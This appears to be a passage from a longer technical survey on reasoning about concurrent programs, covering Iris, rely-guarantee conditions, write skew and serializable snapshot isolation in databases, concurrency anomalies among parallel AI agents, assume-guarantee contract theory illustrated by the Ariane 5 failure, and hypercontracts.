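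Iris, a later separation logic for concurrent programs, extends ownership to auxiliary variables, now usually called ghost state. *A flexible specification approach for verifying total correctness of fine-grained concurrent modules* (2023) explains that Iris assertions describe which resources a process owns as well as which facts are true. For the two increments, the first process can own the right to change a, and the second the right to change b, while a shared invariant states that x = a + b. The assertion "a = 0" is then stable because no other process can change a.

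Iris has few built-in concepts for sharing. It derives its invariants, and its rules for updating ghost state along with the program, from a much smaller base logic, which *Iris on Indirection Theory* (2026) reconstructs in the proof assistant Lean. Users can therefore define new kinds of ghost state for new patterns of sharing without inventing a new logic.

### The cost of describing what others may do

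The main objection to rely-guarantee is that a rely condition has to summarise everything the rest of the system may do. In the original method, the rely condition covers the whole state. Vafeiadis and Parkinson complain that the prover must check it against every update, even one that obviously cannot interfere. They also report that Jones still regarded a satisfactory compositional approach to concurrency as an open problem. Apt and Olderog add that finding suitable conditions may be as difficult in practice as proving interference freedom.

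Ownership removes part of this objection, because the rely condition then has to describe only shared data. The condition can also be much simpler than the behaviour it summarises. In Jones's search, "t never rises" is enough for any number of processes, however each one searches its part of the array. But someone still has to find a condition weak enough for the other processes to meet and strong enough for the proof to work.

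Software can find some of these conditions. *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain* (Tobler and Smith, 2026) describes an analysis that uses each process's code to find when it may write to each variable, ignoring the values written. In the paper's example, one process needs x to stay at 0 while z is 0. The other can set x to 1, but only when z is 1, and neither process changes z. The analysis finds the condition "x changes only when z is 1". Under this condition, "x = 0 and z = 0" is stable, so the proof succeeds.

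The automated analysis may allow for interference that never happens, and Tobler and Smith expect this loss of precision to grow with the length of the process in one of the analysis's two versions. The analysis also requires the code of every process. If some of that code is unavailable, someone has to write the rely condition by hand and justify it some other way.

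## Write skew, where correct transactions together break a rule

A large database serves many programs at once, and new ones are added over time, so nobody can write a rely condition that covers them all. Databases therefore offer a general protection, the transaction, which is a group of reads and writes that should take the database from one consistent state to another. A transaction ends either by committing, which makes its writes permanent and visible to other transactions, or by aborting, which discards them.

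### Serializability and snapshot isolation

An execution of several transactions is serializable if it has the same result as running them one at a time in some order. If each transaction preserves an invariant when it runs alone, running them one at a time in any order preserves it, and so does every serializable execution. Separate proofs therefore compose, and programmers can check each transaction without looking at the others.

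The traditional way to achieve serializability is two-phase locking. A transaction locks every item before reading or writing it, and takes no new locks once it has released one. Several transactions can hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock prevents any other transaction from locking it. Waiting for locks slows transactions down, so databases also offer weaker isolation levels, which run faster but allow some non-serializable results.

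Snapshot isolation is a popular weaker level. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data committed before it started, so its reads never wait for a writer or return a half-finished change. When a transaction tries to commit, the database checks whether another transaction has written any of the items it wrote and committed since it started. If so, the database aborts the transaction that is trying to commit.

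This rule, known as first-committer-wins, makes the two payments from one account safe. Both payments write the same balance, so whichever tries to commit second aborts, and the agent must retry with the new balance of 40.

### Two withdrawals from two accounts

Suppose a customer has two accounts, x and y, with 50 in each. The bank lets either account go negative as long as x + y ≥ 0. Transaction A checks that x + y is at least 60 and then withdraws 60 from x. Transaction B makes the same check and withdraws 60 from y. Either one alone leaves a sum of 40. If they run one after the other, the second one's check fails and it withdraws nothing.

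Under snapshot isolation, they can also run like this:

| Transaction A | Transaction B | Committed x + y |
|---|---|---|
| reads x = 50 and y = 50 | | 100 |
| | reads x = 50 and y = 50 | 100 |
| finds 100 ≥ 60, sets x to −10 | | 100 |
| | finds 100 ≥ 60, sets y to −10 | 100 |
| commits | | 40 |
| | commits | −20 |

First-committer-wins does not stop B, because A wrote only x and B wrote only y.

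A's withdrawal is safe only if "x + y ≥ 60" stays true until A commits, but this assertion is not stable, because B's withdrawal can make it false. Snapshot isolation protects only the value of x, because A aborts if another transaction has changed x since A read it. A reads y but does not write it, so B can change y from 50 and A can still commit.

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) named this anomaly write skew and illustrated it with the same kind of joint-balance rule. The paper examined the 1992 standard for SQL, the main database language, which defined its isolation levels by three forbidden phenomena. In a dirty read, a transaction reads data that another has not committed. In a non-repeatable read, it reads an item twice and finds it changed. In a phantom, it repeats a search and finds new items.

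A snapshot never changes, so snapshot isolation prevents all three as the standard words them, and still allows write skew. The standard separately required full serializability at its highest level, but its table of phenomena led many people to think that excluding the three was enough. Berenson and colleagues gave broader definitions and compared the levels again, with these results among others:

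| Isolation level | Dirty read | Lost update | Phantom | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ UNCOMMITTED | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| READ COMMITTED | no | possible | possible | possible |
| REPEATABLE READ (with locks) | no | no | possible | no |
| Snapshot isolation | no | no | sometimes | possible |
| SERIALIZABLE | no | no | no | no |

A lost update happens when one transaction overwrites another's change without having seen it. Transactions can sometimes break a rule together even when neither overwrites the other's change. Suppose a set of tasks may total at most eight hours. Two transactions each find seven hours and each add a one-hour task. They insert different records, so both commit, and the total is nine.

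*Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008) gives an example in which two simultaneous runs of the same program break a rule. A hospital requires at least one doctor on duty in every shift. The program moves a doctor to reserve, counts the doctors still on duty, and undoes the change if there are none. When it runs alone, it always preserves the rule. But if exactly two doctors are on duty and the program runs for both at the same time, each run still counts the other doctor as on duty. Both runs commit, and the shift has no doctor on duty.

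At the time, programmers could not rely on an isolation level's name to avoid write skew. Oracle and PostgreSQL, two widely used databases, provided snapshot isolation when a program requested SERIALIZABLE.

### Detecting the dangerous pattern

Earlier remedies required someone to analyse all the programs that used a database and alter those that might conflict. As in the method of Owicki and Gries, changing one program meant repeating the analysis and sometimes repairing programs that nobody had edited. This was not feasible for the Wisconsin court system, one of the users that prompted PostgreSQL to adopt a different solution. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) reports that the court system's database had hundreds of tables and that more than 20 full-time programmers were writing new queries for it.

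Cahill and colleagues' solution keeps snapshot isolation but checks for a pattern of dependencies while transactions run. There is an rw-dependency from T to U when T reads an item and a concurrent transaction U writes a newer version that T does not see. T must then come before U in any equivalent one-at-a-time order. In the two-account example, A must come before B because A read the old y, and B must come before A because B read the old x, so no such order exists.

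Alan Fekete and others had proved that every non-serializable execution under snapshot isolation contains two rw-dependencies in a row:

T₁ → T₂ → T₃

T₁ and T₃ can be the same transaction, as they are in write skew between two withdrawals. The database therefore needs only two flags for each transaction, one for an incoming rw-dependency and one for an outgoing one. When a transaction has both flags set, the database aborts one of the transactions involved. This prevents every non-serializable execution, but it also aborts some harmless transactions because the database doesn't check whether the dependencies form a full cycle.

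The pattern also covers anomalies that are harder to see. In an example from Ports and Grittner, a shop files each receipt under the current batch number. One transaction reads the number to file a new receipt. Before it commits, a second transaction closes the batch by raising the number, and a third reports the closed batch's total. The first transaction then commits its receipt under the old number, so the reported total is wrong. The report changes no data, but the other two transactions would be serializable without it.

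To find these dependencies, the database has to keep a record of what each transaction read, even after it commits, until every transaction that overlapped with it has finished. These records do not make other transactions wait.

Ports and Grittner measured the method's overhead in PostgreSQL 9.1, the first production database to use it. Tracking reads increased processor work by 10 to 20 percent in a small test with many rw-dependencies. In a more realistic transaction-processing test, throughput was 5 percent lower than under snapshot isolation when the data fitted in memory, and about the same when the disk was the bottleneck. A simulated auction site handled 422 requests per second, compared with 435 under snapshot isolation and 208 under two-phase locking. Most of the site's transactions only read data, which favours methods that do not block readers.

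### When transactions can run without coordination

Serializability sometimes prevents harmless executions. It also requires transactions to coordinate, which is slow when copies of the data are far apart. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) calculated that coordination between data centres in Virginia and Oregon would limit conflicting transactions to about 12 per second. They then asked exactly when a database can do without coordination.

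Their condition is invariant confluence. Two servers start with copies of a database state that satisfies an invariant I. Each server runs transactions on its own copy and accepts only those that keep I true there. The servers later merge their copies. The transactions are invariant confluent with respect to I if the merged state always satisfies I. Formally, Dᵢ ⊔ Dⱼ must satisfy I for any two states Dᵢ and Dⱼ reachable in this way from a common ancestor, where ⊔ is the merge operation.

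Bailis and colleagues proved that a system can, without coordination, keep I true on every copy, respond to every transaction and eventually make the copies agree if and only if its transactions are invariant confluent.

The rule "every employee belongs to an existing department" still holds after copies are merged if transactions only insert records, because each copy contains a department for each of its employees and merging keeps all the records. Merging can break the rule "there is at least one user" when transactions delete users. If the database starts with two users and each server deletes a different one, both copies are valid, but the merged database has no users. The doctors' program can break its rule for the same reason.

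Whether servers can run transactions independently without breaking a rule depends on the transactions as well as the rule. A rule that every employee must belong to an existing department can break if one server deletes a department while another adds an employee to it. Concurrent withdrawals can break a minimum-balance rule, but deposits can't. The designer of a gate could use the same test to identify which actions the gate can certify independently and which it must check against a shared, current state.

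Many useful rules pass the invariant confluence test. TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale business, has twelve invariants, and ten of them pass for its transactions. With a design that avoided coordination between servers, Bailis and colleagues processed 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, about 25 times the previous best result. But the method protects only the invariants someone has written down. If the list may be incomplete, they recommend serializable transactions instead.

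### Real applications

On 2 March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange. The transfers went through before the exchange updated its balances, so the attacker could overdraw one account after another. Flexcoin lost all the bitcoins it held and shut down.

In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) looked for similar flaws in 12 popular e-commerce applications. Their tool recorded an application's database queries during normal use, then searched for ways simultaneous requests could produce a non-serializable result. They confirmed 22 vulnerabilities in software that ran about two million websites. In three of the applications, a customer could spend the same gift card any number of times by submitting simultaneous checkouts.

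Serializable isolation would not have prevented 17 of the 22. In those cases, the programmers had not put all the related steps into one transaction. For example, the check and the purchase ran separately. A database can make each transaction behave as if it ran alone, but other transactions can still run between two that belong together. The audit covered every kind of non-serializable behaviour, so these figures do not show how common write skew is.

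Practitioners disagree about the remedy. *Developer's Responsibility or Database's Responsibility?*, a study of 93 real concurrency bugs by Cheng, Han and colleagues, describes views ranging from making serializable databases faster to accepting weaker isolation and its consequences.

Amazon chose weaker isolation for its cloud database Aurora DSQL, which offers only snapshot isolation. Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Aurora DSQL*. Developers already know this level from PostgreSQL, where it is now called REPEATABLE READ. It causes far fewer aborts, because transactions conflict only when they write the same items, and reads are much more common than writes. Few customers of Amazon's older Aurora database choose SERIALIZABLE for production.

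Brooker and colleagues acknowledge that write skew limits which business rules transactions can enforce, but report that customers build correct applications with two workarounds. A transaction can use the command FOR UPDATE to claim the records it reads as if it were going to write them. Or the developer can make conflicting transactions write the same record, such as one that stores the sum x + y, so that first-committer-wins applies. Both workarounds require the developer to notice the risk first. The customers' preference shows that they value speed and familiarity, but it is weak evidence that their applications are safe, because write skew can corrupt data without an error message.

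### AI agents that share state

AI agents increasingly work in parallel on the same files, databases and servers. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) describes write skew between two coding agents. A refactoring agent finds no references to an item called providing_args and deletes its definition. At the same time, a debugging agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it. The agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, but the program now refers to a definition that no longer exists.

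Mraz and colleagues also had agents make a similar change to Django, a framework for building websites. Agents working in parallel, ordered only by which task had to follow which, finished about 40 percent sooner than agents working one at a time, but they made errors. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning agent to find the dependencies it had missed. The new plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as sequential work. Parallel work can therefore be both correct and faster once the dependencies are known, but here the planning agent found them only after its first plan had failed.

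The researchers propose that the software coordinating the agents record everything each task reads and writes. They doubt that full serializability suits agents, whose tasks are long and can start further tasks.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do aim for serializability in *CoAgent*. They ran two agents on a live computing cluster where a faulty update had left several services on a bad version. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. The other had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one service that would later receive a little real traffic. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, and the canary agent copied its service before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad version. This would not have happened if one agent had finished before the other started, whichever went first.

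### Why databases' methods suit agents poorly

A database transaction often takes milliseconds, but an agent can spend minutes or hours on a task, and under two-phase locking it holds its locks the whole time. Agents also tend to read widely before they act, so two agents can easily hold read locks that block each other's writes.

The main alternative is optimistic concurrency control, in which a transaction runs without locks and keeps its writes private until it commits. Before the commit, the database checks whether anything the transaction read has changed, and if so, the transaction starts again. For an agent, a restart can discard many minutes of work.

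Both methods also assume that the system can hold back or undo a transaction's writes. But an agent repairing a live cluster has to see the effect of one change before deciding on the next, and no system can undo a sent email.

CoAgent relies on an agent's ability to work out whether a change matters to its plan, which ordinary transactions cannot do. The system gives the agents a fixed order at the start and aims for the same result as if they had run one at a time in that order. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which can ignore the change or redo only the affected steps. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes and reapplies them, using an undo procedure that each tool supplies in advance.

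Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. Without this restriction, an agent that keeps x at half of y and another that keeps y at half of x could correct each other forever.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict:

| Method | Time for the canary task | Correct result on that task | Average speed over ten pairs, relative to one agent at a time |
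|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | no | about 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13 percent of all trials ended correctly. Optimistic control used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as running one agent at a time, and CoAgent used 1.15 times as many.

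CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that agents respond correctly to notifications. In five of a hundred trials, an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues used an inexpensive model and expect stronger ones to do better. The guarantee would still depend on the AI's judgement, a dependence that a gate with proof certificates is meant to avoid.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the agent's judgement

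Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, puts the guarantee in the surrounding software instead. In Khan's model, an agent reads shared data, spends some time generating its output, and then writes. The study defines four anomalies:

- Stale generation: the agent writes output based on data that has since changed.
- Phantom tool: the agent plans with a list of tools that changes before it acts.
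- Causal cascade: the agent builds on another agent's work, which that agent later withdraws.
- Tool-effect reordering: actions take effect in a different order from the one in which the agents committed them.

Khan wrote detectors for all four and used Verus, a verification tool for Rust, to prove that they report an anomaly exactly when the definition applies. The development has 274 machine-checked proof obligations. Khan also found that, as with the two accounts, giving an agent a consistent snapshot does not prevent stale generation unless the data it read stays unchanged until it writes.

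The proofs assume that a model's input fully determines its output. Language models normally give varying answers to the same input, but some systems make the assumption hold by recording outputs and replaying them. In systems that don't, Khan's detectors can miss anomalies, although the ones they report are still real. The three systems that Khan tested most extensively with language models prevent only stale generation, and one of them does so only under extra conditions.

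Prevention added less overhead in these tests than in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Serializable snapshot isolation increased token use by about 8 percent on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with OpenAI's gpt-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies may differ partly because an abort discards less work in Khan's tests, where the basic unit is a single round of reading, generating and writing. Lyu and colleagues treat an agent's whole task as one transaction.

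Another option is to keep the slow generation outside the transaction. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) considers two agents that could together overspend a shared budget, as the two payments did. In this design, agents can only propose actions. A central component that can read the whole state checks each proposal against a list of invariants before anything changes. Sterling proves that these invariants hold whatever the agents propose.

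This applies the earlier repair, making the test and the payment a single step, to a whole system. The central check is quick, so the agents can take as long as they like to prepare proposals. But the check catches a stale plan only if the plan violates a listed invariant. In the canary example, someone would have had to write down in advance that a canary must match the current version of its service.

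Irreversible actions still require some waiting if the agents' plans can change. CoAgent holds back a payment or an email until every earlier agent in the order has committed. Mraz and colleagues would like outside services to accept tentative actions that take effect only after confirmation. An agent could then reserve a flight and a hotel, and confirm them once it knew the account could cover both.

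## Contracts made of an assumption and a guarantee

People who build an AI agent usually can't read the code of components such as an airline's booking service. Makers of cars and aircraft have the same difficulty with parts they buy. They give each supplier a specification, and they need to know before the parts exist that any parts meeting those specifications will work together. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general theory of such specifications as part of a European research project. In this theory, a contract pairs an assumption about a component's environment with a guarantee the component gives when the assumption holds.

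Rely and guarantee conditions also pair an assumption with a guarantee, but they describe the steps of programs that share data. A contract can also cover voltages, temperatures or response times.

### Behaviours, environments and implementations

The theory starts from a set ℬ of all conceivable behaviours. A behaviour gives a value, or a history of values, to every variable in the system, so a trace is one kind of behaviour. A component M is the set of behaviours it can display, and a property P is the set of behaviours that meet some criterion. M satisfies P if M ⊆ P.

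When two components with behaviour sets M₁ and M₂ run together, only the behaviours possible for both remain, so M₁ ∥ M₂ is the intersection M₁ ∩ M₂. This works only if each component's set allows for everything the others might do, so a component that receives an input i must have a behaviour for every value of i that could arrive.

A contract C = (A, G) is a pair of properties. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define two ways in which a component can relate to it:

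- E is an environment for C if E ⊆ A.
- M is an implementation of C if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E of C.

The largest environment is A itself, so M is an implementation exactly when M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Suppose a part has input i and output o, neither of which is ever negative, and its contract assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ 2i. A part that doubles its input is an implementation. So is a part that squares its input, because i² is at most 2i when i is at most 2. For an input of 3, the squaring part produces 9, which is more than 2i = 6, but the contract does not cover that input.

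Different pairs can express the same contract. Adding "i ≤ 2" to the guarantee above makes it look stronger but changes neither the environments nor the implementations. The theory avoids such false differences by putting each contract in saturated form, which means replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains all behaviours outside A. The example's guarantee becomes "if i ≤ 2, then o ≤ 2i", the largest guarantee that leaves the contract's meaning unchanged. M is then an implementation exactly when M ⊆ G, and we can compare two contracts by comparing their sets. The formulas below all assume saturated form.

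### How contracts differ from Hoare triples and design by contract

A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} describes one program S, relating the state before S runs to the state afterwards. A contract names no component, so several suppliers can compete to implement it. Its assumption can also cover the whole run, as in "The supply voltage stays above 4.5 volts while the part is working", whereas a precondition can describe the voltage only at the start.

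The word "contract" has an older meaning in programming. Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) gave guidelines for making object-oriented software more reliable. In his method, programmers write a precondition and a postcondition for each routine in the program text, along with invariants for larger units, and his language, Eiffel, can test these assertions while the program runs. The assertions are closely related to Hoare's. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) point out in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* that both kinds leave out quantities that change continuously over time, which makes them impractical for a system that controls a physical machine.

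### The basic rule for joining two components

Suppose M₁ implements the contract (A, P), and M₂ satisfies A unconditionally. Then M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P.

M₂ is an environment for the contract because M₂ ⊆ A, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ P by the definition of an implementation.

This is why a deposit can safely run alongside a payment that assumes nothing else lowers the balance.

The proof about M₂ must not rely on M₁. Mutual assumptions, like those between the lift's door and its motor, need a different rule with extra conditions.

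### Refinement and replacing parts

Refinement determines when one contract can safely replace another. C refines C′, written C ≤ C′, if every implementation of C is an implementation of C′ and every environment for C′ is an environment for C. In terms of sets:

C ≤ C′ exactly when A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′

The replacement must make a weaker assumption and give a stronger guarantee. A part that accepts inputs up to 3 and guarantees o ≤ i can replace one that accepts inputs up to 2 and guarantees o ≤ 2i. A part that guarantees o ≤ i but accepts inputs only up to 1 cannot replace it, even though its guarantee is stronger, because the system may send it a 2.

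Refining one contract in a combination also refines the whole combination. A manufacturer can therefore check once that the suppliers' contracts together refine the system's contract, then let each supplier work independently. If a supplier later offers a part whose contract refines the original, the manufacturer doesn't need to repeat the check.

### Combining contracts

The theory has several ways to combine two contracts C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂). In the last row, C = (A, G) is the contract for a whole system and C₁ is the contract for a part that already exists.

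| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Composition, C₁ ∥ C₂ | (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| Conjunction, C₁ ∧ C₂ | A₁ ∪ A₂ | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| Merging, C₁ • C₂ | A₁ ∩ A₂ | (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂) |
| Quotient, C / C₁ | A ∩ G₁ | (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁) |

Composition gives the contract for two components working together. It is the strictest contract that meets three conditions for all implementations M₁ and M₂ and every environment E of the combination:

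- M₁ ∥ M₂ implements the composite contract.
- M₁ ∥ E is an environment for C₂.
- M₂ ∥ E is an environment for C₁.

The joint assumption can be weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂ because each component is part of the other's environment and may supply some of what it needs. The second condition requires that E lies in A₂ only where M₁ keeps its guarantee, so E ⊆ A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. By the same reasoning, the third gives E ⊆ A₁ ∪ ¬G₂. For saturated contracts, the intersection of these two sets is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), the assumption in the table. The extra term is harmless because it contains only behaviours in which a component breaks its guarantee, and these never occur.

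*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two parts in series. The first assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. The second receives o, assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. The outside world controls only i, so the joint assumption should not mention o. Because o never exceeds i, i ≤ 1 is enough to satisfy both assumptions, and the composite contract assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i. If the second part assumed only o ≤ 2, the first part's guarantee would satisfy that assumption whenever i ≤ 2, so the joint assumption would be i ≤ 2.

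Conjunction and merging combine contracts for the same component. One team may specify what a chip calculates and another how fast, and each specification is called a viewpoint. Suppose the first contract guarantees a correct result if the voltage is steady, and the second guarantees a result within a millisecond if the temperature stays below 40 degrees. In a conjunction, each guarantee must hold whenever its own assumption does, so a hot chip with a steady voltage must still calculate correctly. Merging requires both guarantees only when both assumptions hold, so it demands less of the chip and more of its environment.

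Kastenbaum and colleagues checked this part of the theory in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They showed, for instance, that the set formulas for refinement and conjunction agree with the definitions in terms of implementations and environments.

### Deriving the contract for a missing part

The quotient C / C₁ is the least demanding contract for a missing part that, together with any implementation of C₁, satisfies the system contract C. The missing part may assume everything the system may assume, plus whatever the existing part guarantees. It must help ensure that both the system's guarantee and the existing part's assumption hold.

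Pacti is also the name of the software tool that Incer, Badithela and colleagues built to calculate such contracts. In one of their examples, the system receives i and produces o′. It has two parts in series, and the second is still to be specified:

| | Input | Output | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | i | o′ | i ≤ 1 | o′ ≤ 2i + 1 |
| Existing part | i | o | i ≤ 2 | o ≤ 2i |
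| Missing part | o | o′ | ? | ? |

The existing part's assumption holds because i is at most 1 under the system's contract, and the part accepts values up to 2. The part therefore guarantees o ≤ 2i ≤ 2, so the missing part may assume o ≤ 2.

The guarantee requires o′ ≤ 2i + 1, but the missing part receives o and has no access to i. Since o ≤ 2i, keeping o′ ≤ o + 1 ensures that o′ ≤ o + 1 ≤ 2i + 1. The missing part's contract therefore assumes o ≤ 2 and guarantees o′ ≤ o + 1.

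We can check the answer by composing the two parts. The missing part assumes o ≤ 2, and the existing part guarantees o ≤ 2i, so i ≤ 1 is enough to meet that assumption. The two guarantees together give o′ ≤ 2i + 1. The composition therefore assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ 2i + 1, which is exactly the system's contract. With i = 1, for example, o is at most 2 and o′ is at most 3.

A fixed limit of o′ ≤ 3 would be too weak, even though o′ never needs to exceed 3. If i is 0, the system must keep o′ at or below 1, but a part constrained only by the fixed limit could still produce 3.

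The exact quotient is slightly more permissive than this contract. A part that could read i directly and always produced 2i + 1 would complete the system, but it would break o′ ≤ o + 1 whenever o was less than 2i. Pacti uses the stricter contract so that each contract mentions only the part's own inputs and outputs. The exact formulas also grow quickly as operations are chained, which makes them hard for people to read and for software to process. Simplifying a quotient makes the contract stricter than necessary, and simplifying a composition makes it looser. Both results are sound, but they may rule out a part that would have worked.

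The same method can set a target for a machine-learning component. Incer and colleagues consider a self-driving car approaching a crossing. The car has an object detector that feeds a controller. The system's contract requires the car to meet its safety rule for pedestrians with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d, the distance to the object, is between 1 and 10. The controller assumes that the detector recognises a pedestrian with probability p ≥ 0.6, and guarantees that the car meets the rule with probability at least 1.58p − 0.622.

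The quotient gives the detector's contract, p ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d and p ≥ 0.6. The detector has to recognise about 96 percent of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 71 percent at distance 5. Beyond a distance of about 6.7, the controller's minimum of 60 percent applies. An engineer can compare these figures with the detector's results on test images without analysing its neural network. The comparison doesn't show that the car meets its requirement unless the detector does as well on the road as on the test images, and no contract in the example guarantees that.

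### Ariane 5 and a limit nobody declared

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. That system's design, and especially its software, came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

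Part of this software converted the horizontal bias, a value related to horizontal speed, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The unit treated this as a fault and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

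The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. It continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement that made Ariane 4's countdown easier to restart, and Ariane 5 did not need that requirement.

The engineers identified seven variables that might be too large to convert, but protected only four to limit the processor's workload. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

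In contract theory, the software implemented a contract that assumed the horizontal bias fits into 16 bits. This assumption held in the Ariane 4 environment but not in Ariane 5's. The unit's specification omitted the assumption and, by agreement among the project partners, Ariane 5's trajectory. The Inquiry Board concluded that declaring the unit's limits would have revealed the mismatch, and that such declarations should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

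Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, concluded that the rocket would probably have survived if its developers had used a language and method with built-in assertions. They proposed that the conversion routine should begin with the precondition horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias. They thought tests might have caught a violation, but they mainly argued that a competent quality team would have checked every call against the precondition. They accepted that the flight software would probably have run with the checks switched off to save time.

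Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software for military aircraft, disputed this. One of his objections in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) is that the proposed precondition is wrong. It applies to a routine that receives an integer, but the failure occurred earlier, when a floating-point number was converted to an integer. It also has no lower limit, so it would accept large negative numbers that don't fit in 16 bits.

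An earlier draft, *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (Garlington, 1997), lists what else would have had to go right for even a correct precondition to help. The developers would have had to write down a condition they thought could never fail. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to read the code, pick this assertion out of many, and have the Ariane 5 data to check it. Because the horizontal bias is a calculated value, they would also have had to work back through the calculation to find which trajectories made it too large. This is the same kind of step as turning "o ≤ 1" into "i ≤ 1" in the series example, but much harder.

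Tests with the assertions switched on would have had the same problem, because the unit's supplier did not have Ariane 5's trajectory. Leaving the checks on in flight would have raised the question of what to do when one failed. The unit did detect its error, and it shut down as specified. Garlington argues that a realistic test of the complete system would have exposed the fault without assertions. The Inquiry Board likewise found that a ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have revealed it.

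In an online discussion of the article, Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada, agreed that interfaces should state their requirements, but found the claim about Eiffel entirely unconvincing. Jézéquel replied that design by contract was neither sufficient nor necessary to save the rocket, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new system.

The evidence supports this weaker claim. Deciding whether E ⊆ A requires both the component's assumption and a description of its new environment, and Ariane 5's engineers had left both out of the specification. A written assumption would have given them a reason to ask for the trajectory, but we can't tell from the inquiry whether they would have asked.

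### When the assumption is false

If the environment breaks the assumption, the contract guarantees nothing. The saturated form makes this explicit, because G contains every behaviour outside A. For this reason, Ariane 5's inertial reference system could shut down in flight without breaking its contract. Likewise, the certificate for the agent's second payment guaranteed nothing once the first payment had gone out.

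In the extreme case, A is empty because the assumption contradicts itself. Every component then implements the contract, so proving that one does is worthless. Checking that some real environment can satisfy A catches this mistake, but it does not show that the component's actual environment will satisfy A.

A guarantee can also be impossible to meet. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink, 2021) calls a contract consistent if it has at least one implementation. A component cannot restrict its own inputs, so no component can implement a contract that guarantees i ≤ 2 for an input i without also assuming it. The simple set model does not detect this error unless it also requires each component's set to contain a behaviour for every possible input.

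### Requirements that compare several runs

Ordinary contracts also cannot express hyperproperties, which concern the set of all traces, because A and G are sets of single traces. This limit remains even when every assumption holds.

In *Hypercontracts*, Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021) consider a circuit with a public input P, a secret input S, an output O, and an input H that is 0 when the user has no right to the secret. When H is 0, O must not depend on S, a requirement known as non-interference.

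Suppose each variable is a single bit and some set T of traces captures the requirement for H = 0. A circuit that always outputs 0 reveals nothing about S, so T must contain all its traces. The same is true of a circuit that always outputs 1. Together, these two circuits produce every combination of P, S and O, so T must contain every trace. But then a circuit that copies S to O also satisfies T, although it reveals the secret completely, so no such T exists. To show that a circuit breaks the requirement, we need two traces with the same public input and different outputs.

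Hypercontracts solve this by using sets of components instead of sets of behaviours. A hypercontract is a pair (ℰ, 𝒮), where ℰ is the set of permitted environments and 𝒮 is the set of acceptable complete systems. A component M implements the hypercontract if M ∥ E belongs to 𝒮 for every E in ℰ. For the circuit, ℰ contains the environments in which H is 0, and 𝒮 contains the systems whose output depends only on H and P. An ordinary contract (A, G) is the special case in which ℰ contains all subsets of A and 𝒮 contains all subsets of G.

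Hypercontracts also have formulas for composition and the quotient. Incer and colleagues use the quotient to work out what to add to a partly built circuit so that the whole circuit does not leak the secret.

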